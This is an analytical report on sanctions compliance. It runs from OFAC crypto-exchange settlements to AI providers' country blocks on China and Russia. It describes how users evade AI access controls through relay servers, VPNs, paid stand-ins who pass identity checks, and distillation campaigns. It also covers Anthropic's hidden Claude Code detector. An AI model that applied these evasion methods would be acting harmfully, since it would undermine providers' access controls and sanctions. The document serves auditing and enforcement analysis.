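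The facts about Exodus are OFAC's findings. In the settlement agreement, OFAC did not make a final determination that Exodus broke the law, and Exodus did not admit a violation, though it promised not to contradict the agreement publicly. Exodus may spend $630,000 of the settlement on its own compliance controls, but it must account for the money by 30 November 2027 and pay any amount OFAC does not accept. Each year for five years, a senior executive must explain to OFAC how the company is keeping its commitments, which include independent testing of its controls.

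### Kraken, Poloniex and ShapeShift

Kraken, a US crypto exchange, had a working sanctions programme, but it checked customers' IP addresses only when they opened an account, not when they later traded. People who had signed up elsewhere could therefore trade from Iran, and they appear to have done so 826 times between 2015 and 2019. OFAC (2022) said that Kraken had reason to know this from its own IP data. Kraken found the problem, reported it and began automatically blocking addresses in sanctioned places. BitMEX allegedly had the same gap, but OFAC's account of Kraken describes nothing like BitMEX's exemption for American addresses.

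Poloniex, an exchange in Boston, operated for 16 months without a sanctions programme. In May 2015 it began reviewing new customers but not existing ones, so people who had given an address in a sanctioned country at sign-up could generally keep trading. Staff also began monitoring IP addresses then. They contacted some account holders and closed some accounts, but Poloniex did not start blocking the addresses until June 2017. It added controls for Crimea two months later, although the US had imposed sanctions there in December 2014. OFAC (2023) counted 65,942 apparent violations involving 232 customers, and 87% of them concerned Crimea. OFAC gave credit for improvements that a new owner, Circle, made before the investigation began.

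ShapeShift, incorporated in Switzerland but run from Denver, had no sanctions programme during the period OFAC examined. It had IP addresses for at least some customers and conceded that these were the only location data it collected, but it did not screen them. It adopted a programme only after receiving a subpoena, according to OFAC (2025). OFAC said that ShapeShift had failed to exercise "a minimal degree of caution or care", which is close to the guidelines' description of recklessness. For Kraken and Poloniex it used the milder phrase "due caution or care". OFAC still classed ShapeShift's violations as non-egregious, like those of the other two companies.

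| Company | Apparent violations | Value of transactions | Base penalty | Settlement | Share of base | Settlement per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 826 | $1.68 million | $840,289 | $362,159 | 43% | $438 |
| Poloniex | 65,942 | $15.34 million | $99.24 million | $7.59 million | 7.7% | $115 |
| ShapeShift | 17,183 | $12.57 million | $39.52 million | $750,000 | 1.9% | $44 |
| Exodus | 254 | Not stated | $4.77 million | $3.10 million | 65% | $12,218 |

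ShapeShift had the weakest controls of the three exchanges but paid the least per violation. Kraken reported itself and paid ten times as much, so the last column makes no sense as a ranking of fault.

One reason is that OFAC counted violations differently. At Exodus, it counted the occasions on which staff helped a customer. At the exchanges, it counted transactions, and because of how Poloniex's software processed orders, many of its transactions were tiny, some worth less than a dollar. The schedule assigns $1,000 even to a 50-cent trade, so Poloniex's base penalty was more than six times the total value of its sanctioned customers' transactions. OFAC then reduced the penalty by over 92%, citing the small trades among other reasons. The same problem would arise with any service that handles a customer's business in many small pieces. If OFAC counted each request to a language model as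 a violation, one busy API customer could lead to a larger base penalty than a thousand people using a chat window.

Kraken's base penalty came from the lower column of the grid because it reported itself; otherwise, the base would have been at least twice as high. OFAC said it settled with ShapeShift for a low amount partly because the company had closed and had little money left. The Exodus average combines two very different amounts. At 65% of the base, each egregious violation cost $245,505 and each of the others cost $650. Kraken also agreed to spend $100,000 on controls on top of its payment, while Exodus's compliance spending is part of its settlement amount.

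The reasoning in these settlements is more useful than the amounts, but not all of it bears on whether a control worked. OFAC treated the violations' small share of each company's business as a mitigating factor at Exodus, Poloniex and ShapeShift. At Exodus, they came to a fraction of a percent of downloads and support inquiries. This share is different from the leak rate. A company that has few would-be customers in Iran and admits all of them has a leak rate of 100%, even though its Iranian business is a tiny share of the total. The share of business is therefore some indication of harm, but very little indication of whether the control worked.

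OFAC's named factors also leave out false blocks. OFAC may consider humanitarian activity, or whether it would have licensed the dealings, but its penalty grid sets no fine for turning away thousands of customers who were entitled to service. A company concerned only with OFAC therefore has a reason to block too many customers.

### What FinCEN means by "wilful"

OFAC considers wilfulness and recklessness separately. When assessing wilfulness, it asks whether the company knew that its conduct was, or probably was, illegal. FinCEN's civil definition of wilfulness, which applied to Binance's admission, includes recklessness. In a footnote to its penalty assessment against the bank Capital One, FinCEN explained that the government need only show reckless disregard or wilful blindness, not that the bank knew it was breaking the law. Courts have also accepted recklessness as wilful in civil cases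 about unreported foreign bank accounts, according to Money Laundering News' *Conduct Performed Without Knowledge Still Can Lead to the Most Serious Penalties* (2018).

The law firm Proskauer objects in *FinCEN's $390 Million Case Against Capital One* that this standard is "murkier" than the one in criminal cases, where prosecutors must prove an intentional violation. As Proskauer reads the case, FinCEN alleged weak monitoring and other reckless or negligent failings at Capital One, and inferred wilfulness largely from what the bank already knew. That inference seems reasonable, since carrying on after a warning can fairly be called reckless disregard. Proskauer's objection to the label is stronger, because most readers will take "wilful" to mean deliberate.

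In 2026 FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million for "willful" violations and stressed that it was a repeat offender. The company admitted the violations, according to FinCEN's *UBS Consent Order* (2026). Paxful, a crypto platform, admitted to FinCEN in 2025 that it had wilfully failed to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. Both admissions were made in civil cases, so neither establishes that anyone meant the controls to fail. Someone looking for a sham restriction has to look beyond the word "willful" to the facts, such as Binance's "VIP Handling" policy.

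### The Justice Department's three questions

A company under criminal investigation often points to its compliance programme, so prosecutors need to tell a working programme from one that exists mainly on paper. They start with three questions from the U.S. Justice Department's manual, which the department also applies to criminal antitrust cases. Is the programme well designed? Is the company applying it "earnestly and in good faith", which the manual restates as giving it enough resources and power to function? Does it work in practice?

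The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (last updated September 2024) elaborates on the questions and tells prosecutors to allow for a company's size, industry and geographic reach. The department adopted a new corporate enforcement policy in March 2026 but still expects companies to find the root causes of misconduct and run effective compliance programmes, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

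The second question is the most closely related of the three to good faith, and an investigator can answer it without guessing at motives. The investigator can find out how many people worked on a control, what they spent and whether anyone could overrule them. Binance's chief compliance officer deferred to the business team over Customer A, so the compliance programme lacked power, whatever its budget.

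This test was never applied to OFAC's civil cases, but they show that a programme can do badly on one of its questions and well on another. Kraken's programme had a design fault, since it assumed that customers would stay where they had signed up, but Kraken appears to have been operating it seriously, because it found the fault and reported it. Exodus had a rule that its staff did not know about and that users accepted by agreeing to the terms, so the control existed almost entirely on paper. Poloniex's staff followed up suspicious logins for two years before the company began to block them. OFAC does not say whether staff had asked for a block and managers had refused, which would mean the programme lacked power, or whether nobody had thought of it, which would mean the design was poor.

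Whether a programme works in practice is the hardest of the three questions to answer fairly. Every country block lets some users through, so a programme can be judged only against an estimate of what a reasonable control would have caught.

### Does the scheme reward ignorance?

In all four settlements, OFAC based its case partly on location data the company already had. The three exchanges had data that included IP addresses, and Exodus had what customers had told its staff. Dechert reads the Poloniex and Swedbank Latvia settlements to mean that companies that collect location data must use it. The obvious objection is that a company might then do better not to collect any.

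In 2009, a commenter asked OFAC to drop "reason to know" from its factors and consider only actual knowledge. OFAC replied that this "would invite Subject Persons to act with willful blindness". The factor covers "all readily available information", so ignoring a file does not help a company. OFAC also considers whether a company arranged its business to avoid knowing. Liability does not depend on knowledge, so a company with no data can still owe a penalty.

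This is a good reply for IP addresses. A website needs a visitor's IP address to respond, so even a company that chooses not to store the address has it readily available. OFAC has also widened its advice. In the Poloniex case, it told companies to use all available location information. In the ShapeShift case, it wrote of ensuring that such data "is gathered and employed". Three months later, in the Exodus release, it said companies should screen for location "especially when available", which implies that they should also do so when the data is not available.

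The reply is weaker for information that costs money to collect or intrudes on customers, such as the identity of a beneficial owner. Such information is hard to describe as readily available to a company that has never asked for it. How much a company must ask depends on what diligence is reasonable, and OFAC does not prescribe a single programme for every business. A company may also have good privacy reasons for keeping few records. None of the four settlements addresses this question, because in each the company had the information and did not act on it.

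However fault is defined, a company that keeps no records can also face a smaller penalty because OFAC can't prove all its violations. Suppose two companies each carry out 1,000 forbidden transactions worth $500 each. The first logs IP addresses, finds the transactions and reports them, so its base penalty is $250,000. The second keeps no location records. If OFAC discovered all 1,000 transactions and judged them non-egregious, the second company's base penalty would be $1 million, but its expected penalty would still be lower than the first company's if the chance of discovery were below 25%. Without records, though, OFAC might be able to prove only 200 transactions. The base penalty would then be $200,000, which is less than the first company's even if discovery were certain. The guidelines let OFAC estimate the value of a large number of violations, but it still needs grounds for thinking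 they occurred.

If OFAC concludes that the second company kept no records in order to stay ignorant, and treats the violations as egregious, the base penalty for the same 200 transactions rises to about $75.5 million. Keeping no records would then save money on average only if the chance of discovery were below roughly one in 300. A company that logs the addresses and never looks at them does badly whether or not OFAC reaches that conclusion, because it has preserved the evidence without earning the credit for reporting it. OFAC's reasoning therefore works well against companies that ignore the records they have, but deterring companies from keeping no records depends on showing why they chose not to keep them.

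## Country blocks on AI models, and what VPN and relay use shows about them

AI providers, like the companies in the OFAC settlements, have information about their customers' locations, but it is often wrong for the people they most want to exclude. A user in China who goes through a relay looks like an account holder in another country. An auditor therefore has to work out how much a provider could have known about its users' locations before judging what it did.

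### The providers' rules

Anthropic's country block covers people and businesses in unsupported places, as well as companies elsewhere that are controlled from those places, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). China is one of the unsupported places. OpenAI publishes a list of places where developers can use its API, and Google does the same for its Gemini API.

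From 20 November 2026, outside services need OpenAI's approval to give their users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). This should make it easier for OpenAI to act against relays, because it only has to show that a reseller lacks approval, not that the reseller's customers are in China.

An auditor also needs to know when a rule began. In November 2026 Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) points out that the rule dated from the previous year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had described most of the changes due that month as clarifications of existing rules. An auditor who measured enforcement only from November would miss about a year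 when the rule already applied.

### How a provider guesses where a user is

A provider cannot directly see a user's location, so it combines several clues. When people register, Anthropic asks for a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address, according to Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who has studied the Chinese market for Claude. *Free trial abuse*, by the payments company Stripe, lists a mismatch between a card's country and the IP address among the warning signs of fraud.

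| Clue | Excluded users who may get through | Entitled users it may wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| Country of the IP address | Anyone behind a VPN or relay | People whose address the database places in the wrong country |
| Lists of VPN and data-centre addresses | Users of unlisted addresses or of proxies that run through home connections | Staff on a company VPN, and businesses whose software runs in a data centre |
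| Country of the phone number | People with a borrowed or rented foreign number | Migrants who kept their old number |
| Country of the payment card | People with a foreign card, or who pay a reseller instead | Foreign students and migrants who pay with a card from home |
| Computer's time zone | People whose computer shows another zone | Travellers who left their computer on home time |
| Pattern of use | People who use little, or spread their use over many accounts | Offices that share an account, and customers who automate heavy work |

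Lists of data-centre addresses are much more useful for a chat window than for an API. People normally chat from a home, an office or a phone, so a data-centre address is unusual. API requests come from software, which businesses often run on rented servers in data centres. A provider that refused API traffic from data centres would lose a large part of its legitimate business, and relay traffic looks much the same as traffic from legitimate customers.

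Combining clues helps less than it seems to, because several clues are often wrong about the same people. Suppose that a phone number, a card and a time zone each wrongly point to China for 2% of entitled users. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong for only 8 entitled users in a million (0.02³). But if 1% of entitled users were recent emigrants from China who still had all three, the clues would all be wrong for at least 10,000 in a million. A provider that refused anyone for whom all three clues pointed to China would refuse all of them.

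Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per head in April 2026, and Qian hints that people in China account for some of it. Qian also mentions using Claude from mainland China through a VPN without triggering an identity check. But Singapore is a rich city with many regional headquarters, which could also explain the heavy use. Time of use and language would not separate the two explanations, because Singapore keeps the same time as China and many Singaporeans write in Chinese. Anthropic could instead compare the cards and phone numbers of its Singapore accounts with those of accounts elsewhere.

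Nearly all these clues fail at once when people connect through a relay, because the clues describe the relay or whoever supplied its accounts. Some suppliers even recruit real people to pass document checks. The only clues that still come from the hidden users are their pattern of use and anything the provider's own software detects on their computers.

### What the relay count measured

The best public measurement of relays comes from Team Cymru, a security company that studies internet traffic (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the count later passed 80,000. Those first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so a provider could not remove most relays by blocking one or two hosts.

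A longer search also finds relays that were there from the start, so the larger count does not mean that relays multiplied sevenfold. The true number could also be higher than the count. More than 99% of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two publicly available programs. Nearly all operators may use those two programs, or the researchers may have been better at recognising them than private ones.

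The team then examined a cluster of 304 relays on rented servers in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to it. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Uploads averaged at most about 3.5 gigabytes per address. That is far more than a person could type, but one address may serve a whole office, and programming tools send large files of code automatically.

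Only 17 relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, less than 6% of the cluster even if all 17 belonged to it. The cluster's other relays may have reached Claude less directly, served other companies' models or done something else. The 17 uploaded about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic and downloaded 1.4. Markovic notes that so much uploading could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't see the prompts or answers, so they couldn't tell what anyone was using the models for.

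Ordinary programming work could produce the same ratio. Language models generally keep no memory between requests, so the user's software resends the whole conversation at every turn. If each message and each answer is one unit long, the first request is 1 unit, the second is 3 and the third is 5. After *n* turns the software has uploaded *n*² units and downloaded *n*, a ratio of *n* to 1. A 58-turn conversation therefore gives 58 to 1, ignoring compression and network overhead, and programming tools can take that many steps on a single task. Harvesting long answers to short questions would produce a lower ratio.

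### Relays that swap the model

A relay's customer may not be using the advertised model. Qian describes an audit of 17 API proxies by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, who found widespread model swapping. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00% on a medical test through a proxy, against 83.82% through Google's own API. If the real model was as accurate through the proxy as through Google, at most 44% of the requests reached it (37.00 ÷ 83.82), and the share would be that high only if the substitute got every question wrong. If the substitute got a quarter right, the share falls to about 20%. These estimates assume that the proxy did not spoil genuine answers in some other way, such as by cutting off the prompts.

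Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested 10 commercial gateways, which sell access to several companies' models through one account. They asked questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and required each answer to list its steps in a fixed format. They trained software to recognise each model by features such as accuracy, number of steps and style. They also held 25-turn conversations to check whether the service lost facts from earlier turns. They found undisclosed model substitutions, poorer memory and bills that did not match the advertised prices. A gateway can be a lawful business, so these results do not show how many of the 80,000 relays swap models.

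A relay count is a poor measure of leakage. It can be too high, because someone in China who pays for Claude but receives a Chinese model has not got past Anthropic's block. It can also be too low, because one relay may serve thousands of people, while another may serve only the programmer who owns it. According to Qian, some Chinese developers run their own relays to keep their data away from resellers. Calculating a leak rate also requires the number of failed attempts, which nobody outside the providers has.

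### Distillation and the US advisory

The US government's main worry about relays is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

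Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese laboratories using 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries. OpenAI told a US House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could reach. A provider that examined accounts one at a time might therefore see nothing unusual. It would have to notice that thousands of accounts were behaving alike.

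On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say the companies used relays as well as official APIs, cloud companies and other intermediaries, switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

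The dates the advisory gives for DeepSeek cannot all be right. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and R1 itself came out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so Moonshot did not need to get past a country block to use it.

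Before the advisory appeared, Qian had made a broader objection to official accounts of this kind. Students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary programmers all use relays, so the laboratories are a small part of a large market. Some relay operators may sell records of their customers' conversations as training data, which would link these users to the laboratories, but Qian treats systematic selling as unverified. An auditor should therefore not treat relay use as evidence of distillation, or assume that a provider that has stopped one has stopped the other.

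The agencies ask American AI companies to do three things immediately:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, including new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage and subscriptions with far more use than their price suggests.
- Subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
- Share information with other model providers, cloud companies and API intermediaries, because a campaign spread over several companies may look small to each.

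The advice about altering answers makes a provider's good faith harder to judge. A provider that follows it keeps a suspect account open and may keep charging for it, which from outside looks the same as tolerating the account for its revenue. If the suspicion is mistaken, a customer entitled to use the service gets worse answers, doesn't know why and has nothing to appeal against. An honest provider could record why it altered each account's answers, when it would review that decision and what it did with any money it charged.

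### Closures, a hidden detector and complaints

Anthropic took the most visible action in 2026, though the evidence for it varies in quality. Around 1 July, a Chinese blogger wrote that Anthropic had closed the accounts of nearly all Claude users in China. Huxiu republished the article as *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026). The blogger had lost one of two paid accounts, which is better evidence of a wave of closures than of nearly all users losing their accounts.

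At about the same time, a programmer found a hidden detector in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. The detector looked for two Chinese time zones and compared the web address the tool sent requests to with a list of 147 entries, including Chinese AI laboratories and many relays. It reported the result to Anthropic through barely noticeable changes to the punctuation of the date in each request. *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户* (杨, 2026) dates the code to a version released on 2 April. *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026) reports that the check ran only if the user had redirected the tool's requests to a proxy or similar service, so a clock set to Chinese time was not enough to flag a user.

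Anthropic confirmed that the detector existed. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said it was an experiment, begun in March, to counter account reselling and distillation. Shihipar said the company had since introduced stronger measures. It had already planned to remove the code, Shihipar added, and would do so in a release at the start of July. China still warned users that Claude Code had "security backdoor vulnerabilities", and Anthropic defended the detection as necessary for security (Hale, 2026, *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*).

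The detector is fairly good evidence that Anthropic wanted to find relays, since a company that secretly welcomed Chinese customers would have had little reason to build it. Relay operators could have avoided a check they knew about, so the secrecy had a practical purpose, but it also meant that users did not know what the tool was reporting about their computers. Anthropic withdrew the code soon after its exposure, which doesn't necessarily mean it gave up, since a detector is of little use once everyone understands it. An auditor could check whether the stronger measures were running before July. The detector also gave Anthropic about three months of information on particular accounts. If Anthropic closed those accounts, the information was part of a working control, but if it left them open without a reason, it would be in a worse position than a provider that never looked.

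Press reports in early July suggested that larger customers had also been getting access. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reported that Chinese companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through routes such as overseas entities and cloud services, and that Anthropic was stepping up detection. The claim about Ant comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the *Financial Times*, according to *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026). These reports concern access that continued after Anthropic tightened its ownership rule in September 2025, but they do not establish when Anthropic learned of it.

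Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes complaints in October from Claude users who said Anthropic had closed their accounts after they proved their identity with Russian documents. Anthropic's rule concerns location and ownership rather than the nationality shown on a passport, so a Russian citizen who lives in Berlin and works for a German company should be entitled to an account, and closing it would be a false block.

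However, the passport may not have been the reason for the closures. EconoTimes notes that an identity check can follow access from an unsupported place, so some of these users may have been under suspicion before they showed any document. It also found that some people reported closures after showing a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. Their continued access is evidence against a blanket ban on nationalities, but it could also result from uneven enforcement of such a ban. Anthropic could settle the matter by counting how many accounts it has closed among Russian and Chinese passport holders whose other records consistently place them in supported countries.

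### Does a large relay market mean a weak block?

One argument that the block is weak is that excluded customers can pay less than entitled ones, so the block does little to deter them. Relays sell access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price, and online communities publicly rank them by price and reliability, according to Qian. When Anthropic closes an account, suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours.

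The opposite case is that nobody would need relays if the block were easy to pass. Customers of a relay expose their work to a stranger and may not get the model they paid for. People in China can generally use ChatGPT with a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign means of payment, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, whereas Claude users report suspensions even after taking those precautions. Relays grew up more recently, as a way to buy access abroad and resell it in China. On this view Anthropic made evasion too hard for many individuals, who now pay specialists to do it. A commentator on the forum LessWrong likewise calls the relay market the "natural endgame" of the bans in *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*

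The second argument better explains why Claude users turned to relays, but it does not explain the discount. Avoiding a block costs money, so evasion alone should make access cost more than the official price. Qian attributes the low prices to other practices, including collecting free trial credits, dividing one subscription among many people, paying with stolen cards and swapping models. A 90% discount would attract customers even in countries with no block. The size of the relay market therefore reflects demand for both evasion and cheap tokens, which Team Cymru's count does not separate. A fall in the count would not show that the providers had improved, either. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers that relays could steal accounts and monitor their devices (The Star, *Leaks and backdoors*, 2026), and that warning alone might reduce demand.

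Three kinds of internal record would be more informative than the size of the market. One is how long a provider takes to close a relay account after detecting it. Suppose that relays open 100 accounts a day with each of two providers. The first closes every account after 30 days, so about 3,000 are open at a time. The second closes them after three days, so about 300 are open. Once the numbers settle, both providers can announce 36,500 closures a year, but an account that costs a relay $30 to obtain comes to $1 a day with the first provider and $10 a day with the second.

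How quickly a provider closes an account after detecting it is better evidence of good faith than how quickly it detects the account, because detection depends largely on skill and resources, while closure depends on what the provider chooses to do. Some delay before closure is reasonable, because staff may watch one account to find the rest of its network or may need to hear an appeal. If most accounts close within days of detection but a few large ones stay open for months, the provider should be able to explain each exception.

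An auditor could also check how providers handled Team Cymru's list of relay addresses. Team Cymru shared the addresses it had found with the affected providers, so each provider had specific information from a known date. The auditor could find the accounts that had connected from those addresses and see what happened to them. Even an honest provider might find few matches, because a relay may contact the provider from a different address from the one its customers use, or pass requests through another service, and a hosting company may since have rented the address to someone else. But a provider that never checked the list against its own records would have trouble claiming that it honestly didn't know about those accounts.

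The last record is the revenue that the provider kept from accounts it had flagged. Binance had an obvious reason to tolerate its American VIPs, who paid it fees on every trade. An AI provider that sells flat-rate subscriptions has a less clear motive. A relay may divide a $200 monthly plan among many people and use far more computing than $200 would buy through the API, so the provider could save money by closing the account. Relays that pay for each token are more like Binance's VIPs, because their payments rise with their use. An auditor should therefore examine the two kinds of account separately. If a provider quickly closed shared subscriptions but repeatedly gave flagged API customers more time, it could report many closures while keeping its most valuable customers.

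## Identity and ownership checks on business customers

A provider that cannot tell where a customer's traffic comes from can still ask who the customer is. A person can prove their identity by showing a passport and their face. A company also has a registration, owners and a source of money to check, but all of these may be genuine even if the account serves someone the provider excludes.

### What each step proves

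Suppose an invented company called Tanager, with an office in Singapore, wants API access, and its office manager goes through the check.

A manager at the business first submits a government identity document and perhaps a live selfie. If the document is genuine and the face matches, the provider has good evidence that a real person of that name took part, but the check doesn't show who will use the account afterwards. Other people normally use a business's account, since one manager may pass the check on behalf of 200 programmers, and most of the requests will come from their software.

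Resellers can get around identity checks by paying strangers to complete them. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, recounts a viral post on the Chinese social network RedNote. The poster claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to complete identity checks for Claude accounts that the poster would then resell. No independent source has confirmed that any such deal went through, but the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for accounts in Indonesians' names. The accounts cost 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $50 to $340 at seven yuan to the dollar), and the sellers did not guarantee that Anthropic would leave them open.

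Better detection of forgeries does little against a stand-in, who shows the camera a real face that matches a real document. Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's checks, analysed more than 27 million selfies that businesses in various industries had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. Antipov reports that in 86.2% of cases someone had shown the camera a fake image or another imitation. Persona's figures cover only failed attempts, so they cannot show how many stand-ins passed.

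Tanager next gives its legal name, address and registration number. If these match the official register, the company exists. But many registers are public and a stranger could copy the details, so OpenAI may request evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for the company. Even an authorized applicant may represent a shell company that has no staff and buys access for someone else.

The provider then needs to know Tanager's beneficial owner. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes owners in its published list of what a business applicant should have ready. OpenAI's list includes the intended use, and the company's risk screening may cover ownership. A provider can look up the owners itself, starting from the registration number, but this stops working if it reaches a holding company in a country that keeps ownership records private.

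A payment by itself shows only that somebody is willing to pay. A transfer from a bank account in Tanager's name is better evidence of the customer's identity than a card payment, because the bank should have checked Tanager too. Payments can also reveal a relationship that doesn't appear in the registration. If a company in Shanghai pays the bills of a supposedly independent firm in Singapore, the provider has a good reason to ask why.

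All this information goes out of date as owners sell shares, staff leave and accounts change hands. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks existing users for identification and allows no exceptions. A second selfie shows that the original person is still available, so it should catch a reseller who paid a villager once, but not one who can still call on the villager. In September Persona introduced a service that re-examines suspicious checks after people have passed them, though Antipov notes that it is unclear whether Anthropic uses it.

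Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. Anthropic started its identity screening a year later. OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person makes stand-ins harder to use, because a reseller who wants 20 accounts has to find 20 people. The limit also obstructs a consultant who honestly manages accounts for three clients. Anthropic publishes no such limit, although it may apply one without announcing it.

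Passing an identity check does not guarantee access either. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a long-standing customer complained that OpenAI had refused access to its advanced models after an outside company confirmed that the customer's ID was real. The customer said OpenAI gave no reason and allowed no second attempt. This is one side of one case, but OpenAI confirms in its guidance that verification is only part of eligibility and that it does not explain individual decisions.

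### Anthropic's 50% rule

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its country block to companies controlled from unsupported places, wherever they operate. It said that companies from China and other restricted places were still using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and that their governments could compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. By then, Anthropic knew that a company's registration in a permitted country was not enough to make it eligible.

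The rule excludes companies "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from an unsupported place. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Companies controlled from there by other means are also excluded.

The announcement does not explain how to count indirect holdings, and the method can change the answer. One method multiplies the percentages along the chain. The other treats a company as belonging entirely to whoever has a majority of it, then counts what that company owns. Here are four ways a Shanghai company might hold part of Tanager:

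| Shanghai company's holding | By multiplication | By following majorities | Excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of Tanager | 36% | 60% | Yes, if majorities count |
| 60% of a holding company that owns 45% of Tanager | 27% | 45% | Not on ownership alone |
| The same, plus 10% of Tanager directly | 37% | 55% | Yes, if majorities count |
| 30% of Tanager directly, in shares with ten votes each | 30% | 30% | Yes, through control |

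Multiplying the ownership stakes measures how much of Tanager's profit could reach Shanghai. In the first row that is only 36%, but the Shanghai company can outvote everyone else in the holding company, which can outvote everyone else in Tanager. Following majorities fits the rule better, because Anthropic's stated concern is who can give a company orders. Under multiplication, an owner could also get below the threshold by adding another company to the ownership chain.

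In the last row, the Shanghai company has 300 votes for every 70 held by the other shareholders, or 81% of the total. Even the 45% stake in the second row could give it control if the other shareholders were numerous and rarely voted. A provider can find a majority stake in a list of shareholders, but it must read the company's constitution and any agreements between its owners to find unusual voting rights. An honest provider might reasonably miss the last arrangement. If it had a shareholder list showing the first arrangement and approved Tanager anyway, it would have reason to know of the breach.

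Press summaries of the policy in force since 12 November 2026 differ on whose ownership counts. EconoTimes says it covers majority stakes held by people or organisations in unsupported regions, while Meduza says it covers stakes held by people or organisations from those regions. A Canadian software firm owned by a Chinese citizen who has lived in Toronto for 20 years would be eligible under the first description but perhaps not under the second, so an auditor should work from the policy's own wording.

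Identity documents are also little help in enforcing the ban on overseas employees of companies in unsupported regions, because passports and driving licences do not name an employer.

Anthropic began identity screening in April 2026, seven months after the ownership rule, and applied it to some consumer accounts, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026). It may have investigated business customers in other ways before then, such as by buying data on corporate ownership. An auditor should ask how many customers Anthropic examined in those seven months and how many it removed.

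### Ant's Singapore accounts and ByteDance's expenses

The best-known alleged breaches of the ownership rule come from a *Financial Times* investigation in July 2026. People familiar with the matter said Ant, the Chinese financial technology company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* reports that, according to five ByteDance employees, the company let engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, which the engineers used through VPNs. The Free Press Journal reported that some companies also used foreign subsidiaries to reach Claude on cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure.

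An identity check would probably not have stopped Ant, because a real manager could have presented a real passport on behalf of a real Singapore company. Anthropic would have had to ask who owned that company. If the account was in Ant's name, the answer was easy to find. If another business held the contract, Anthropic may have had much less information to work with. Published reports don't include the name on the contract or the dates when Anthropic opened and closed the accounts, so we can't tell from them whether it had reason to know of Ant's involvement.

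ByteDance's use of Claude would not have triggered an ownership check, because Anthropic would have seen only individual subscribers paying with their own cards. Only ByteDance's expense records showed the company's involvement. Anthropic could still have noticed a group of accounts that shared an office network or work email domain. OODA Loop's summary states that ByteDance does not facilitate access to Claude, but paying for it comes close, and Anthropic prohibits both using Claude from China and helping others do so.

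The Free Press Journal reports that these practices apparently broke Anthropic's terms but not US or Chinese law. The main issue for an auditor is therefore whether Anthropic described its restriction truthfully. In response to the investigation, Anthropic repeated that it prohibits such access and said it works with partners to detect and ban violators. It also described itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic did not claim in this response that the restriction always works, and it had publicly acknowledged the problem of subsidiaries ten months earlier. An auditor can test the statement about detection against Anthropic's records of account closures.

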